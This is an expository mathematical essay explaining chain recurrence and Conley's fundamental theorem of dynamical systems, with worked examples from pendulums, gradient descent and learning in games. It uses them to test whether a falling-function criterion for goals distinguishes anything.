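# Chain recurrence and Conley's fundamental theorem of dynamical systems as a test for goals

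## The question and the ideas it needs

A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes over time. Examples include a swinging pendulum and a group of players who adjust their strategies as they play. In 1978 the American mathematician Charles Conley proved that, for a very wide class of these systems, the states divide into two sets. The system can return to any state in the first set if arbitrarily small errors are allowed along the way. While it is in the second set, it moves in one direction, and a single function of the state decreases. The computer scientists Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) applied the theorem to game theory in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*. They concluded that every game is a "potential" game, one in which learning moves downhill on some function, if the recurrent states are taken as the outcome.

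Some attempts to explain what a goal is also use falling functions. If a process counts as pursuing a goal because some function falls along its paths, the worry is that everything has a goal, since Conley's theorem supplies such a function for every system. The word "goal" would then no longer distinguish anything.

### The goal criterion

Under the *goal criterion*, a process has a goal if some function of its state falls along its paths until the process settles, and the goal is the set of states where it settles. This criterion is a proposal to be tested, though similar ideas have been published. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor (roughly, a set of states that draws in its surroundings) of a system that energy flows keep far from equilibrium. *Defining optimization*, a web page on the mathematical theory of agents, accepts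 that attractors represent optimizers but grants that the simplest ones are boring examples.

A ball rolling in a bowl shows the appeal. Wherever one drops it, it ends at the bottom, and if someone nudges it on the way it ends there still. Friction drains the ball's energy, the energy is lowest at the bottom, and so a single quantity accounts for the outcome without anyone having to trace a path. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, works through the calculation for a pendulum with friction, whose bob moves on a circular arc much as the ball does. Write θ for the angle from the vertical, v for the angular velocity, m for the mass, l for the length, g for gravity and b for the strength of the friction. The energy is

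E = ½ml²v² − mgl cos θ,

and along any path it changes at the rate

dE/dt = −bv².

That rate is never positive. It is zero only for an instant at each turning point of the swing, so the energy falls over every stretch of time unless the pendulum is permanently at rest. It can stay at rest either hanging straight down or balanced exactly upright. Only exceptional starting states lead to the upright position, and the slightest push makes the pendulum fall from it, yet the criterion as worded includes both positions in the goal.

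Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a pendulum returning to rest as a clear example of a system that is not goal-directed, and contrasts it with a woodpecker hunting for grubs. So the example that makes the criterion attractive is also one where the criterion conflicts with a common judgement.

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, looks like a better case, because here people choose the function on purpose. A loss L assigns to each setting w of the network's weights a number that measures its error. Each step then moves the weights a little way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

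wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ).

The gradient ∇L points uphill, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the steps were infinitely small, the weights would follow a smooth path called the gradient flow. The loss would fall along this path at a rate proportional to the square of the gradient's length, and it would stop falling only where the gradient is zero.

The loss can rise when steps have finite size. Suppose the loss is L = ½Sx², a parabola with curvature S. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so when S exceeds 2/η, x flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how real networks reach this threshold without diverging. In one run, which trained an image classifier with η = 0.01, the greatest curvature of the loss reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The weights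 began to oscillate and the loss rose, but the oscillation then pushed the curvature back below the threshold and the loss came down again. This cycle repeated through the rest of training, so the loss fell over long spans despite its short-term rises.

Cohen and colleagues also informally derived an equation for the time-averaged path, the "central flow", along which the loss falls steadily. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) recovers the central flow, without a full proof, as a limit of gradient descent in a valley with very steep walls. He stresses that the ordinary gradient flow cannot approximate the rough path that the weights take in this regime. Since the loss falls steadily along the smoothed path but not along the actual one, anyone who applies the goal criterion has to say which of the two they count as the process.

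### States, paths and where they end

The *state space* is the set of all states a system can be in, with a distance defined between any two of them. For the pendulum, it consists of all pairs of angle and angular velocity. A space is *compact* if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to some state of the space. In ordinary n-dimensional space, the compact sets are the bounded ones that include their edges. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both ends. Without 0 it is not compact, because the sequence ½, ⅓, ¼, ... converges to the missing point. A path in a compact space cannot run off to infinity or into a hole, so it has to accumulate at some state in the space.

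A *flow* moves each state continuously forward and backward in time. If φᵗ(x) is the state that x reaches after time t, then moving for time s and then for time t must give the same result as moving for time s + t. The rule dx/dt = −x makes x decay at a rate proportional to its size, and its flow is φᵗ(x) = x·e⁻ᵗ. A *discrete map* f advances the state in steps, from x to f(x) to f(f(x)), as gradient descent does. Sampling a flow once per unit of time gives a discrete map called the flow's time-one map. For the decay rule, this map multiplies x by about 0.37. A map may not be reversible. For example, squaring sends both ½ and −½ to ¼, so the previous state cannot be recovered from ¼.

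A *fixed point* is a state that never changes, such as a pendulum hanging at rest. A *periodic orbit* is a path that returns to its start after a definite time and then repeats, such as the swing of a pendulum without friction. Many paths never reach either, so we also need the *limit set* of a state x, which is the set of all states that the path from x comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. If a path spirals out towards a circle without touching it, its limit set is the whole circle.

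A map on a circle from *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) makes the remaining terms easy to picture. The state is an angle θ, and each step moves θ to θ + α cos θ, where α is a positive number below ½. The top and bottom of the circle are fixed points. From any other point, the state climbs towards the top along the side it is on.

The top is an *attractor*, a closed invariant set that every path starting near it approaches. (A set is invariant if the motion carries it exactly onto itself.) The attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of states whose paths approach it. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* define this to mean that the path eventually stays inside every neighbourhood of the attractor, however small. In Norton's example the basin is the whole circle except the bottom point.

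Authors use the word "attractor" differently. McGehee (1998) follows Conley's broad usage and notes that some writers would call these sets "attracting sets" and keep "attractor" for sets with further properties. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which an attractor must be minimal, with no smaller attracting set inside it. Under the broad definition, the top of the circle is an attractor, and so is the entire circle, since no path leaves the circle. Under the strict definition, only the top is. If a theory equates goals with attractors, its goals depend on which definition it uses, and under the broad one "being somewhere on the circle" would count as a goal.

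A *Lyapunov function* is a continuous function of the state that never rises along any path of the system. In the 1890s, Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to use such functions to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. Tedrake gives the example dx/dt = −x + x³, with fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. The function V = ½x² changes along paths at the rate −x² + x⁴. Between −1 and 1 this rate is negative except at 0, so every path that starts in this open interval converges to 0, and the interval is the basin of attraction of 0. Outside this interval, V rises along paths when x is below −1 or above 1, so V is a Lyapunov function only for the system restricted to the interval from −1 to 1. On Norton's circle, minus the height of the point is a Lyapunov function everywhere.

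A constant function never rises along the paths of any system, so a Lyapunov function is informative only because of where it strictly falls. No function of the state can strictly fall along a periodic orbit, because the orbit returns to its starting state and the function must return to its starting value. The *complete* Lyapunov function of Conley's theorem strictly falls everywhere outside the recurrent part, which is as much as a continuous function can do in general. "Settling" in the goal criterion must therefore include approaching a set on which the function has stopped falling, even if motion continues inside that set.

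### Games

A *finite game* has finitely many players, a finite list of strategies for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of choices. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the first wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. A *pure strategy* is a single choice, such as heads. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. A *profile*, pure or mixed, consists of one strategy for each player. Players value a mixed profile by their expected payoff.

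A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) that every finite game has at least one if mixed strategies are allowed. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability one half.

Matching Pennies is a *zero-sum game*: the payoffs add up to zero in every profile, so one player's gain is the other's loss. At the opposite end are games in which incentives line up. Two drivers who approach each other on an unmarked road both get 1 if they keep to the same side, each say to their own left, and both get 0 otherwise. This is a *potential game*, in which one function Φ of the profile records every player's gain from changing strategy. Whenever player i alone switches from s to s′,

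Φ(after) − Φ(before) = uᵢ(after) − uᵢ(before),

where uᵢ is that player's payoff. For the drivers, Φ is simply the payoff that they share.

Matching Pennies has no such function. If both coins start on heads, the second player gains 2 by switching to tails, then the first gains 2 by following, the second gains 2 by going back to heads, and the first gains 2 by following again. Both coins are now back on heads, but Φ would have to be 8 higher than it was at the same profile. Periodic orbits rule out strictly falling functions for the same reason, since a quantity that depends only on the state cannot keep changing in one direction around a loop.

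### Learning as a dynamical system

Equilibrium is a condition on a profile, and it leaves open how players might get there. A learning rule fills that gap by prescribing how each player adjusts. The *replicator dynamic*, which comes from evolutionary biology, is the rule that matters most for what follows. Let xₛ be the probability that a player gives to strategy s, let uₛ be the expected payoff of s against what the other players are currently doing, and let ū be the player's average payoff under the current mixture. Then

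dxₛ/dt = xₛ(uₛ − ū)

for every player and every strategy. Strategies that do better than the player's average gain probability, and those that do worse lose it. It is the limit, as the step size goes to zero, of multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm in which players repeatedly multiply the weight of each strategy by a factor that grows with its payoff and then play in proportion to the weights.

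The factor xₛ keeps a strategy with probability zero at zero, so every pure profile is a fixed point of the replicator dynamic. This includes profiles that no sensible player would stay in, such as the one where the two drivers head straight for each other. The fixed points include all Nash equilibria and many other profiles.

In the drivers' game, let x and y be the probabilities with which the two drivers keep left. The equation becomes

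dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1), dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2x − 1),

so each driver drifts towards whichever side the other favours. The expected value of Φ rises along every path until the motion stops, as Papadimitriou and Piliouras show for potential games in general, and −Φ is accordingly a Lyapunov function. In Matching Pennies, with x and y now the probabilities of heads, the same substitution gives

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1), dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

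Because of the minus sign, the first player chases the second while the second runs away. Every path that starts with both players mixing is a closed loop around the equilibrium, unless it starts at the equilibrium itself. In some games, learners move away from equilibrium. For example, in a two-player game that Lloyd Shapley devised, with three strategies for each player, paths that start near the only Nash equilibrium spiral away from it and approach a cycle through six pure profiles (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*).

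These examples treat a game and a learning rule together as one dynamical system. The state is the current mixed profile. The game determines the payoffs at that profile, and the rule turns them into a direction of movement, so the current profile alone determines what happens next. The state space is the set of all mixed profiles, which is compact because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 inclusive and add up to 1. The replicator equation is smooth enough to have exactly one solution through each state, forward and backward in time. It therefore gives a flow on a compact space for every finite game, which is the setting of Conley's theorem.

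Applying a different rule to the same game gives a different system, and some rules do not give a flow. In best-response dynamics, for example, players move straight towards whichever strategy is currently best for them. When two strategies tie, the rule allows a set of directions, so more than one path can leave the same state.

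## Conley's theorem of 1978 and how it is proved

When the state of a system has only two coordinates, it is fairly easy to say where its paths can end. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, from the beginning of the twentieth century, a path that stays in a bounded region of the plane with only finitely many fixed points settles at a fixed point, approaches a periodic orbit, or approaches a loop of fixed points joined by paths that run from one to the next. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) explains this intuitively by the fact that paths in the plane cannot cross. A periodic orbit, for example, separates the states inside it from those outside, and no path can get from one side to the other.

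In three dimensions a path can pass over or under a loop, and the motion can be chaotic. Learning in even a small game can involve more than two dimensions. If two players have two strategies each, two probabilities describe the state, but in Shapley's game each player has three strategies, so the state has four coordinates. According to Milionis and colleagues, topologists spent decades looking for a notion of "cycle" that would make higher dimensions as orderly as the plane.

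Conley's theorem uses a looser notion of return, called chain recurrence. In the preface to his 1978 book, which Norton quotes, Conley contrasted the planets, whose motion differential equations describe very accurately, with animal populations, where only a rough relation can be found between the obvious variables and their rates of change. He wanted to study such processes "in rough terms". Moeckel (1988) points out in *Some comments on 'The gradient structure of a flow'* that the book states the theorem, but that the proof and the first appearance of chain recurrence are in an earlier report. Conley wrote that report at IBM in 1972, and a journal printed it after his death as *The gradient structure of a flow* (Conley, 1988).

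### Chains, and an adversary who controls the rounding errors

Papadimitriou and Piliouras explain chain recurrence with a story. Alice simulates a system on a computer that makes a rounding error of at most ε at each step. A demon, Bob, sits inside the computer and chooses each rounding error. He wants Alice to believe that her starting state is periodic. If he can do this for every ε > 0, the starting state is chain recurrent.

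The formal definition for a flow φ has a second parameter, a minimum time T between errors. An *(ε,T)-chain* from x to y consists of states x = x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ = y and times t₀, ..., tₙ₋₁, each at least T, such that

d(φ(tᵢ, xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) < ε for every i,

where d is the distance and φ(t, x) is the state that x reaches after time t. Alice follows the flow from xᵢ for a time tᵢ, Bob moves the result by less than ε to xᵢ₊₁, and she continues from there. A state x is *chain recurrent* if there is an (ε,T)-chain from x back to itself for every ε > 0 and every T > 0. Bob may use a different chain for each ε and T, and it may be as long as he likes.

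The minimum time matters because, as Norton notes, errors that come too often can add up to motion that looks nothing like the flow. Take dx/dt = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1, the example from Tedrake in the previous section run backwards in time. Paths that start to the right of 0 go to 1, and those that start to the left go to −1. The speed never exceeds 0.39. If Bob could push the state by 0.01 every thousandth of a time unit, he would move it at a speed of 10 and could take it anywhere in the interval. With a minimum time of 1 between pushes, the flow can undo each push before he makes the next.

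Suppose Alice starts at ½ in this system, with T = 1 and ε = 0.3. After one unit of time she is at about 0.84, and after any longer time she is further right. Bob can move her by less than 0.3, so she stays to the right of 0.54. The flow then takes her beyond 0.84 again before he can move her again. She never gets back to ½, so ½ is not chain recurrent. The same reasoning, with a smaller ε or a larger T where necessary, rules out every state except −1, 0 and 1. Those three are fixed points, so if Alice starts at one of them, she stays there without Bob's help.

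Fixed points and periodic orbits are always chain recurrent, but other states can be too. Papadimitriou and Piliouras describe two points that move around circles of equal length at constant speeds whose ratio is irrational. The pair never returns exactly to its starting position, but it comes arbitrarily close, so a small bump from Bob can return it to the start.

Chains also relate different states. In the example, Bob can lead Alice from 0 to 1 for every ε and T. He nudges her slightly to the right of 0, lets the flow carry her almost to 1, and closes the remaining gap with a last push, but he cannot lead her back to 0. Two states x and y are *chain equivalent* if he can lead her from x to y and from y to x for every ε and T. This relation sorts the chain recurrent states into classes called *chain components*. The example has three, {−1}, {0} and {1}, with one-way connections from {0}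 to each of the others.

For a flow on a compact space, Conley proved that the chain components are the connected components of the chain recurrent set. This set is closed and invariant, and it contains the limit set of every state, so every path approaches it. It is the same for all distances that give the same convergent sequences. Mike Hurley showed that the flow and its time-one map have the same chain recurrent set, so Alice can check the state once per unit of time and still get the same set.

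### The statement of the theorem

Conley's theorem is that every flow on a compact metric space has a complete Lyapunov function. This is a continuous function g of the state with three properties:

- g strictly falls along every path outside the chain recurrent set.
- Two chain recurrent states have the same value of g if and only if they belong to the same chain component.
- The values of g on the chain recurrent set are nowhere dense, which means that they do not fill any interval of numbers, or even come arbitrarily close to every number in one.

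The third property means that between any two values of g there is a level c that g does not take on any recurrent state. When a path reaches this level, g is still decreasing along it, so g drops below c and stays below. The states where g is at most c therefore form a region that paths can enter but not leave.

In the 1972 report, Conley gives the result a more geometric form. He shrinks each chain component to a single point and shows that this produces another flow on a compact space, in which each component is a fixed point and all other motion goes one way. He calls this reduced system the "gradient part" of the flow, by analogy with the gradient flows of the previous section.

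Norton proposed the name "fundamental theorem of dynamical systems" in 1995. He compared it to the fundamental theorem of arithmetic because it decomposes a system uniquely into basic parts, much as a whole number decomposes into primes. He also anticipated the objection that the theorem is empty because any property divides states into those that have it and those that lack it. He replied that the states outside the chain recurrent set share more than a lack of recurrence, because there is a function that falls along all their paths. The theorem gives much less information about motion inside the set, since a complete Lyapunov function is constant on each component. Lewis (2025), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, remarks that this motion can be extremely complicated.

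### Attractors and their dual repellers

The proof below follows *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (Franks, 2017), which gives it in full for reversible maps, and *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026), which outlines it for flows. The proof builds g from attractors in Conley's broad sense, which need not be minimal.

The proof needs one refinement of the earlier definition of an attractor. Some neighbourhood of A must shrink onto A as a whole, which is a stronger condition than each path starting near A approaching A. For example, on a circle where one point is fixed and all the others move clockwise, every path approaches the fixed point. But a state that starts just past the fixed point has to travel nearly all the way round first, and the closer it starts, the longer this takes. No neighbourhood of the fixed point shrinks onto it,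 so it is not an attractor by Conley's definition.

A neighbourhood that shrinks in this way contains a *trapping region*, a set that the flow carries into its own interior after some time and keeps there. Only large errors can push a state out of a trapping region, and this connects attractors with chains.

Each attractor A has a *dual repeller* A*, the set of states outside A's basin of attraction, whose paths never approach A. If time runs backwards, A* becomes an attractor and A its dual repeller. Every state outside both sets lies on a path that leads from A* toward A, and no path leads from A to A*.

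The flow dx/dt = x − x³ has three pairs of interest:

| Number | Attractor A | Dual repeller A* | States in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {−1} | all x from 0 to 1 | between −1 and 0 |
| 2 | {1} | all x from −1 to 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| 3 | {−1, 1} | {0} | between −1 and 0, and between 0 and 1 |

Conley also counts the empty set and the whole space as attractors, each with the other as its dual repeller. Together they cover the whole space, leaving no states that travel from repeller to attractor, so we can ignore them here. The only states that do not appear in the last column of any of the three rows are −1, 0 and 1, which are exactly the chain recurrent states.

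For every flow on a compact space, the chain recurrent set is the intersection of the sets A ∪ A* over all attractors A. The proof has to show that each of these two sets contains the other.

Suppose first that x lies in neither A nor A* for some attractor A. Then the path from x approaches A, and some trapping region U around A excludes x. For a suitable T, the flow takes both x and all of U well inside U within time T and keeps them there. This leaves a margin between these states and the edge of U. If Bob's errors are smaller than the margin, Alice is in U after the first leg and never leaves. Since x is not in U, she cannot return to x, so x is not chain recurrent. The calculation for the state ½ used this argument, where A is {1}, U contains the states above ½, and the margin is 0.34.

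For the other direction, suppose that x is not chain recurrent. Then for some ε and T, Bob cannot bring Alice back to x. Let V be the set of states he can bring her to from x with this ε and T. If she is in V or on its edge and follows the flow for another time T, Bob could have moved her to any state within ε of where she ends up. These states are therefore also in V, so V is a trapping region and shrinks onto some attractor A. Then x lies outside A ∪ A*. It is not in A because it is not in V, and it is not in A* because the path from x enters V (Bob is free to make no errors) and then approaches A.

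In the example with ε = 0.3 and T = 1, the states Bob can reach from ½ are those above about 0.54. This region shrinks onto {1}, the attractor that excludes ½.

A similar argument shows that two chain recurrent states x and y belong to different components exactly when some attractor A contains one of them and A* contains the other. If so, sufficiently small errors cannot lead from the state in A to the state in A*. Conversely, if for some ε and T Bob cannot get from x to y, the set he can reach from x is a trapping region whose attractor contains x but not y.

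### Adding up one function for each attractor

A flow can have infinitely many attractors, and the next step adds up one function for each, so the proof must first show that the attractors can be numbered. Franks gives a short argument for this. A compact metric space has a countable collection of open sets such that every open set is a union of sets from the collection. On an interval, for example, the open intervals with rational endpoints form such a collection. Since an attractor A is compact, finitely many sets from the collection cover A and stay inside its trapping region. Their union still shrinks onto A under the flow, so this finite selection determines A. A countable collection has only countably many finite selections, so there are only countably many attractors A₁, A₂, A₃, ...

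For one pair A and A*, an obvious function to try is

ℓ(x) = d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, A*)),

where d(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest state of A. It equals 0 on A, 1 on A*, and something in between elsewhere. It may rise along some paths, however. A state that spirals into a fixed point along stretched ellipses comes closer to it and moves away from it by turns.

Two corrections deal with this. Replace ℓ(x) by the largest value that ℓ ever takes from x onwards:

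k(x) = sup of ℓ(φ(t, x)) over all t ≥ 0.

The function k never rises along a path, because a state further along has fewer values of ℓ ahead of it from which to take the largest. k is also continuous. Away from A and A*, all paths that start close together come near A within a common time, after which ℓ is too small to affect the largest value.

The function k can still stay level for a while, if the largest value lies in the future. So one averages it over the future, with weights that decline as time goes on:

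h(x) = ∫₀^∞ e⁻ˢ k(φ(s, x)) ds.

This average, h, falls strictly along every path from A* to A. Outside A, k is positive, and it goes to 0 as the path approaches A, so it must fall at some time. Starting later on the path brings those falls nearer, which lowers h. On the invariant sets A and A*, h stays at 0 and 1 respectively. For a map, Franks replaces the integral with a sum over future steps, weighted ½, ¼, ⅛, ...

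Now let gₙ be the function built in this way for the attractor Aₙ, and add them all up:

g(x) = 2g₁(x)/3 + 2g₂(x)/9 + 2g₃(x)/27 + ..., with the weight 2/3ⁿ on gₙ.

The weights shrink fast enough for the sum g to be continuous. If x is not chain recurrent, it lies outside Aₙ ∪ Aₙ* for some n. Then gₙ strictly decreases along the path of x and no other term increases, so g strictly decreases.

The other two properties follow from the powers of three. At a chain recurrent state x, every gₙ is either 0 or 1, because x lies in Aₙ or in Aₙ*. The n-th base-3 digit of g(x) is therefore 0 or 2, depending on which of the two sets contains x. Two states in the same component have the same digits, and two states in different components differ in at least one digit, because some attractor separates them. The numbers that can be written in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 2 form the Cantor set, which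 is closed and contains no interval, so the values of g at chain recurrent states are nowhere dense.

Bernardi and colleagues use the weights 1/3ⁿ, which halve the function. Weights of 1/2ⁿ could give two components with different digits the same value, because ½ equals ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + .... Razvan's *On Conley's Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (2004) uses powers of two, but for a result that requires only the strict fall.

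### Which of two attractors lies lower

For dx/dt = x − x³ one can write the function down. The ratio ℓ already falls strictly between each repeller and its attractor, so neither correction is necessary. With the attractors numbered as in the table, g₁ is 1 + x to the left of 0 and 1 to the right. In the same way, g₂ is 1 to the left of 0 and 1 − x to the right, while g₃ is 1 − |x| throughout. The sum with weights 2/3, 2/9 and 2/27 is

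g(x) = 2/9 + (20/27)(1 + x) for x from −1 to 0,

g(x) = 2/3 + (8/27)(1 − x) for x from 0 to 1.

Its graph has a peak of 26/27 at 0. It drops steeply to 2/9 at −1 and gently to 2/3 at 1. Someone who saw only this graph might conclude that −1 is the system's real goal and that 1 is an inferior state where it can get stuck.

But replacing x by −x leaves the flow unchanged. The difference between 2/9 and 2/3 comes entirely from numbering {−1} first and {1} second. Swapping the two numbers makes g equal to 2/3 at −1 and 2/9 at 1, and leaves it at 26/27 at 0. Both versions of g are complete Lyapunov functions for the same flow.

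The same method works for any flow. Points in the attractor numbered first have a first digit of 0, so g is at most 1/3 there, while points in its dual repeller have a first digit of 2, so g is at least 2/3. Since any attractor can be numbered first, we can make g lower on any chosen attractor than on its dual repeller.

Suppose, for example, that the two drivers of the previous section get 2 each if both keep left and 1 each if both keep right. The potential Φ is higher when both keep left, so −Φ is lower there. Under the replicator dynamic, however, each convention is an attractor and lies in the dual repeller of the other. Numbering "both keep right" first gives a complete Lyapunov function that is lowest at the convention with the lower payoffs.

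Part of the order is the same in every complete Lyapunov function. In the example, 0 always lies above both −1 and 1, since g has to fall along the paths that lead away from 0. More generally, if Bob can lead Alice from a component C to a different component C′ for every ε and T, then g is higher on C than on C′. Suppose it were lower. By the third property in the theorem, there would be a level c, between the two values, that g does not take on any recurrent state. After one unit of time, the flow would carry every state at or below c to a state strictly below c. Since the space is compact, there would be a margin that small enough errors could not cross, so Bob could not lead Alice from C up to C′.

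The flow thus determines a partial order of its chain components, in which C lies above C′ if chains lead from C to C′. When no chains lead either way between two components, as with two separate attractors, the flow does not determine which lies lower. Norton likewise observes that different complete Lyapunov functions generally order the components differently, but all are consistent with the partial order.

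The values of a complete Lyapunov function are even more arbitrary than their order. Applying any continuous, strictly increasing function to it gives another complete Lyapunov function, as does squaring it if it is nonnegative. Conley showed in the 1972 report that any Lyapunov function for the flow, even a constant one, has Lyapunov functions arbitrarily close to it that strictly decrease everywhere outside the chain recurrent set. Adding a tiny multiple of g is enough to produce one. Exhibiting such a function therefore shows which way the system moves between its components, but it doesn't identify a quantity that belongs to the system in the way that energy belongs to the pendulum.

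### Extensions

Conley worked with flows on compact spaces, and later authors removed most of these restrictions. Franks proves the theorem for reversible maps, and Norton sketches a proof for all continuous maps, including irreversible ones such as squaring. Attractors and dual repellers are less symmetric for irreversible maps, because reversing time no longer gives a well-defined system, but the construction of g still works. Liu (2007), in *The random case of Conley's theorem*, constructs a complete Lyapunov function for random dynamical systems. Kvalheim, Gustafson and Koditschek proved a version in 2021 for a class of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps.

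In a space that is not compact, whether a state is chain recurrent can depend on how we measure distance. Suppose a flow moves every point of an infinite line to the right at constant speed. With the ordinary distance, Bob can never bring Alice back to her starting point. Now suppose we bend the line into a circle with one point missing and measure distances on the circle. Alice eventually comes close to the gap, Bob hops her over it to the far left of the line, and the flow returns her to her starting point. Every state is now chain recurrent, although the motion is the same.

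In papers from 1991 to 1998, Hurley addressed this problem by letting the permitted error vary from state to state. Bob has to succeed for every positive continuous function ε(x), including functions that shrink so quickly towards the ends of the line that he can never make the hop. With this definition, Hurley proved that complete Lyapunov functions exist for maps on any separable metric space, meaning one with a countable set of states that comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Patrão extended the result to continuous time in 2011. Lewis found errors in Patrão's proof and gives a corrected one.

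Conley's g is continuous but may have corners, such as the one at 0 in the example. Hafstein and Suhr proved in 2021 that flows of smooth differential equations have smooth complete Lyapunov functions.

Some systems also have a Lyapunov function that falls strictly in more places than Conley's does. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a circle on which every point of one arc is fixed and all other points move clockwise. Bob can walk Alice across the arc in tiny steps, so every state is chain recurrent and any complete Lyapunov function is constant. Yet a continuous function can fall wherever points move and climb back up along the fixed arc.

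In 1978, the year of Conley's book, Robert Easton introduced a stricter notion that handles such cases, *strong chain recurrence*, in which the sum of all Bob's errors has to be less than ε. To cross the arc he needs errors that add up to at least its length, so only the fixed points are strongly chain recurrent. Fathi and Pageault proved in 2015 that every reversible map on a compact metric space has a Lyapunov function that strictly decreases at every point outside the strong chain recurrent set, and Bernardi, Florio and Wiseman later did the same for flows. However, the stricter notion depends on the choice of distance even in compact spaces, and an arbitrarily small change to the flow can make the strong chain recurrent set suddenly much larger. If the flow on the circle moves the points of the arc clockwise too, however slowly, every state becomes strongly chain recurrent. Conley's chain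 recurrent set never grows suddenly in this way, which suits his aim of studying systems that people know only roughly.

Computers can approximate both the chain recurrent set and the function. They divide the state space into finitely many closed cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another, or back to the same cell, whenever the time-one map takes some state in the first cell into the second. A chain with small enough errors must follow these arrows, so every chain recurrent state lies in a cell with a path of arrows back to itself. A standard algorithm finds all such cells in time proportional to the total number of cells and arrows.

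For dx/dt = x − x³, eight cells of width ¼ are enough to locate the chain recurrent set roughly. The time-one map sends states between ¼ and ½ to states between 0.57 and 0.84, and states between ½ and ¾ to states between 0.84 and 0.95. Arrows from these two cells therefore lead only to the right, and arrows from the two cells opposite them lead only to the left. Only the two cells that meet at 0 and the two end cells have arrows leading back to them. The chain recurrent set therefore lies within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1, and smaller cells narrow it down further.

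A rough version of g assigns a number to each group of recurrent cells and to each remaining cell, so that every arrow between them leads to a lower number. The cells around 0 always get a higher number than the rest. Either end of the interval can get the lowest number, because no sequence of arrows connects the two ends.

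## How much of a system is recurrent: examples and typical cases

The flow dx/dt = x − x³ has only three chain recurrent states, so its complete Lyapunov function falls almost everywhere. The opposite extreme is a system in which Bob can lead Alice from any state to any other with arbitrarily small errors, which makes the whole space a single chain component. Conley's theorem still holds, but the complete Lyapunov function is constant and gives no information about the motion. The whole space can be a single chain component for at least three reasons.

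### Motion that preserves volume

If a frictionless pendulum's energy is capped at some level below that of the upright position, its possible states fill a region around the rest state in the plane of angle and angular velocity. Every path in this region is a closed loop, except the rest state itself. The flow also preserves area, meaning that a patch of states can change shape as it moves but not size.

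By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, motion of this kind keeps returning near where it started. Franks gives a proof for maps, which covers flows through their time-one maps. Let f be a reversible map that preserves volume on a space of finite total volume, and let U be any small open region. The regions U, f(U), f(f(U)), ... all have the same positive volume, so two of them must overlap, since otherwise their volumes would add up to infinity. Running the map backwards from the overlap shows that some state in U returns to U. A refinement of the argument shows that almost every state (all but a set of volume zero) returns arbitrarily close to its starting point.

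Bob can use this even if Alice starts at one of the exceptional states. He picks a tiny region U around her starting state and a state in U that returns to U. After her first step, he nudges her onto that state's path, and when the path returns to U, he nudges her back to where she started. Every state is therefore chain recurrent.

If the space is also connected, there is only one component. For a fixed ε, two states belong to the same group if Bob can lead Alice from each to the other. Each group is an open set, since Bob can adjust the last push slightly to reach any nearby state. A connected space cannot be split into several disjoint open sets, so there is only one group for every ε.

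In a frictionless pendulum, small nudges can move the state gradually from one loop to the next by adding or removing a little energy each time. A complete Lyapunov function must therefore be constant across all the loops, even though their energies differ. Papadimitriou and Piliouras show that the replicator dynamic preserves a form of volume in zero-sum games, and then apply Poincaré's recurrence theorem to learning in those games.

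Friction, however weak, makes the energy fall along every path in the region except the one at rest, so the chain recurrent set shrinks from the whole region to one point. In general, a small change to a system can suddenly shrink the chain recurrent set but cannot suddenly enlarge it.

### A circle on which every path converges to one point

In the circle example from the previous section, one point is fixed and all other points move in the same direction. The flow θ′ = 1 − cos θ behaves this way, with its fixed point at θ = 0.

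The equation has an exact solution, in which cot(θ/2) falls by 1 per unit of time. Suppose Alice starts opposite the fixed point, at θ = π, where the cotangent is 0. After 200 units of time she is 0.01 short of the fixed point. If Bob pushes her forward by 0.015, she lands 0.005 beyond it, and the flow takes her back to π in about 400 more units. With smaller pushes the trip takes longer, but she can always complete it. So every state is chain recurrent, and all states belong to one component.

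In this system even an ordinary Lyapunov function has to be constant. A continuous function V has almost the same value just after the fixed point as just before it, so if V never rises on the way round, it cannot fall either. The quantity 2π − θ does fall along every path, but it is discontinuous at the fixed point. All paths therefore settle at the same state even though no continuous function falls all the way there.

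Small changes to the speed show what chain recurrence detects here. If θ′ = 1.005 − cos θ, the flow itself includes Bob's push, so the state never stops. It completes a lap in about 63 units of time, and every state is periodic. If θ′ = 0.995 − cos θ, the only chain recurrent states are two fixed points, an attractor at about −0.1 and a repeller at about 0.1. The original flow lies on the border between these two kinds of behaviour.

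### Conley's square

Papadimitriou and Piliouras describe an example of Conley's in which a function falls strictly wherever anything moves, and still every state is chain recurrent. The state space is the unit square. All points on its boundary are fixed, and all other points move straight down. One formula with this behaviour is

dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = −x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

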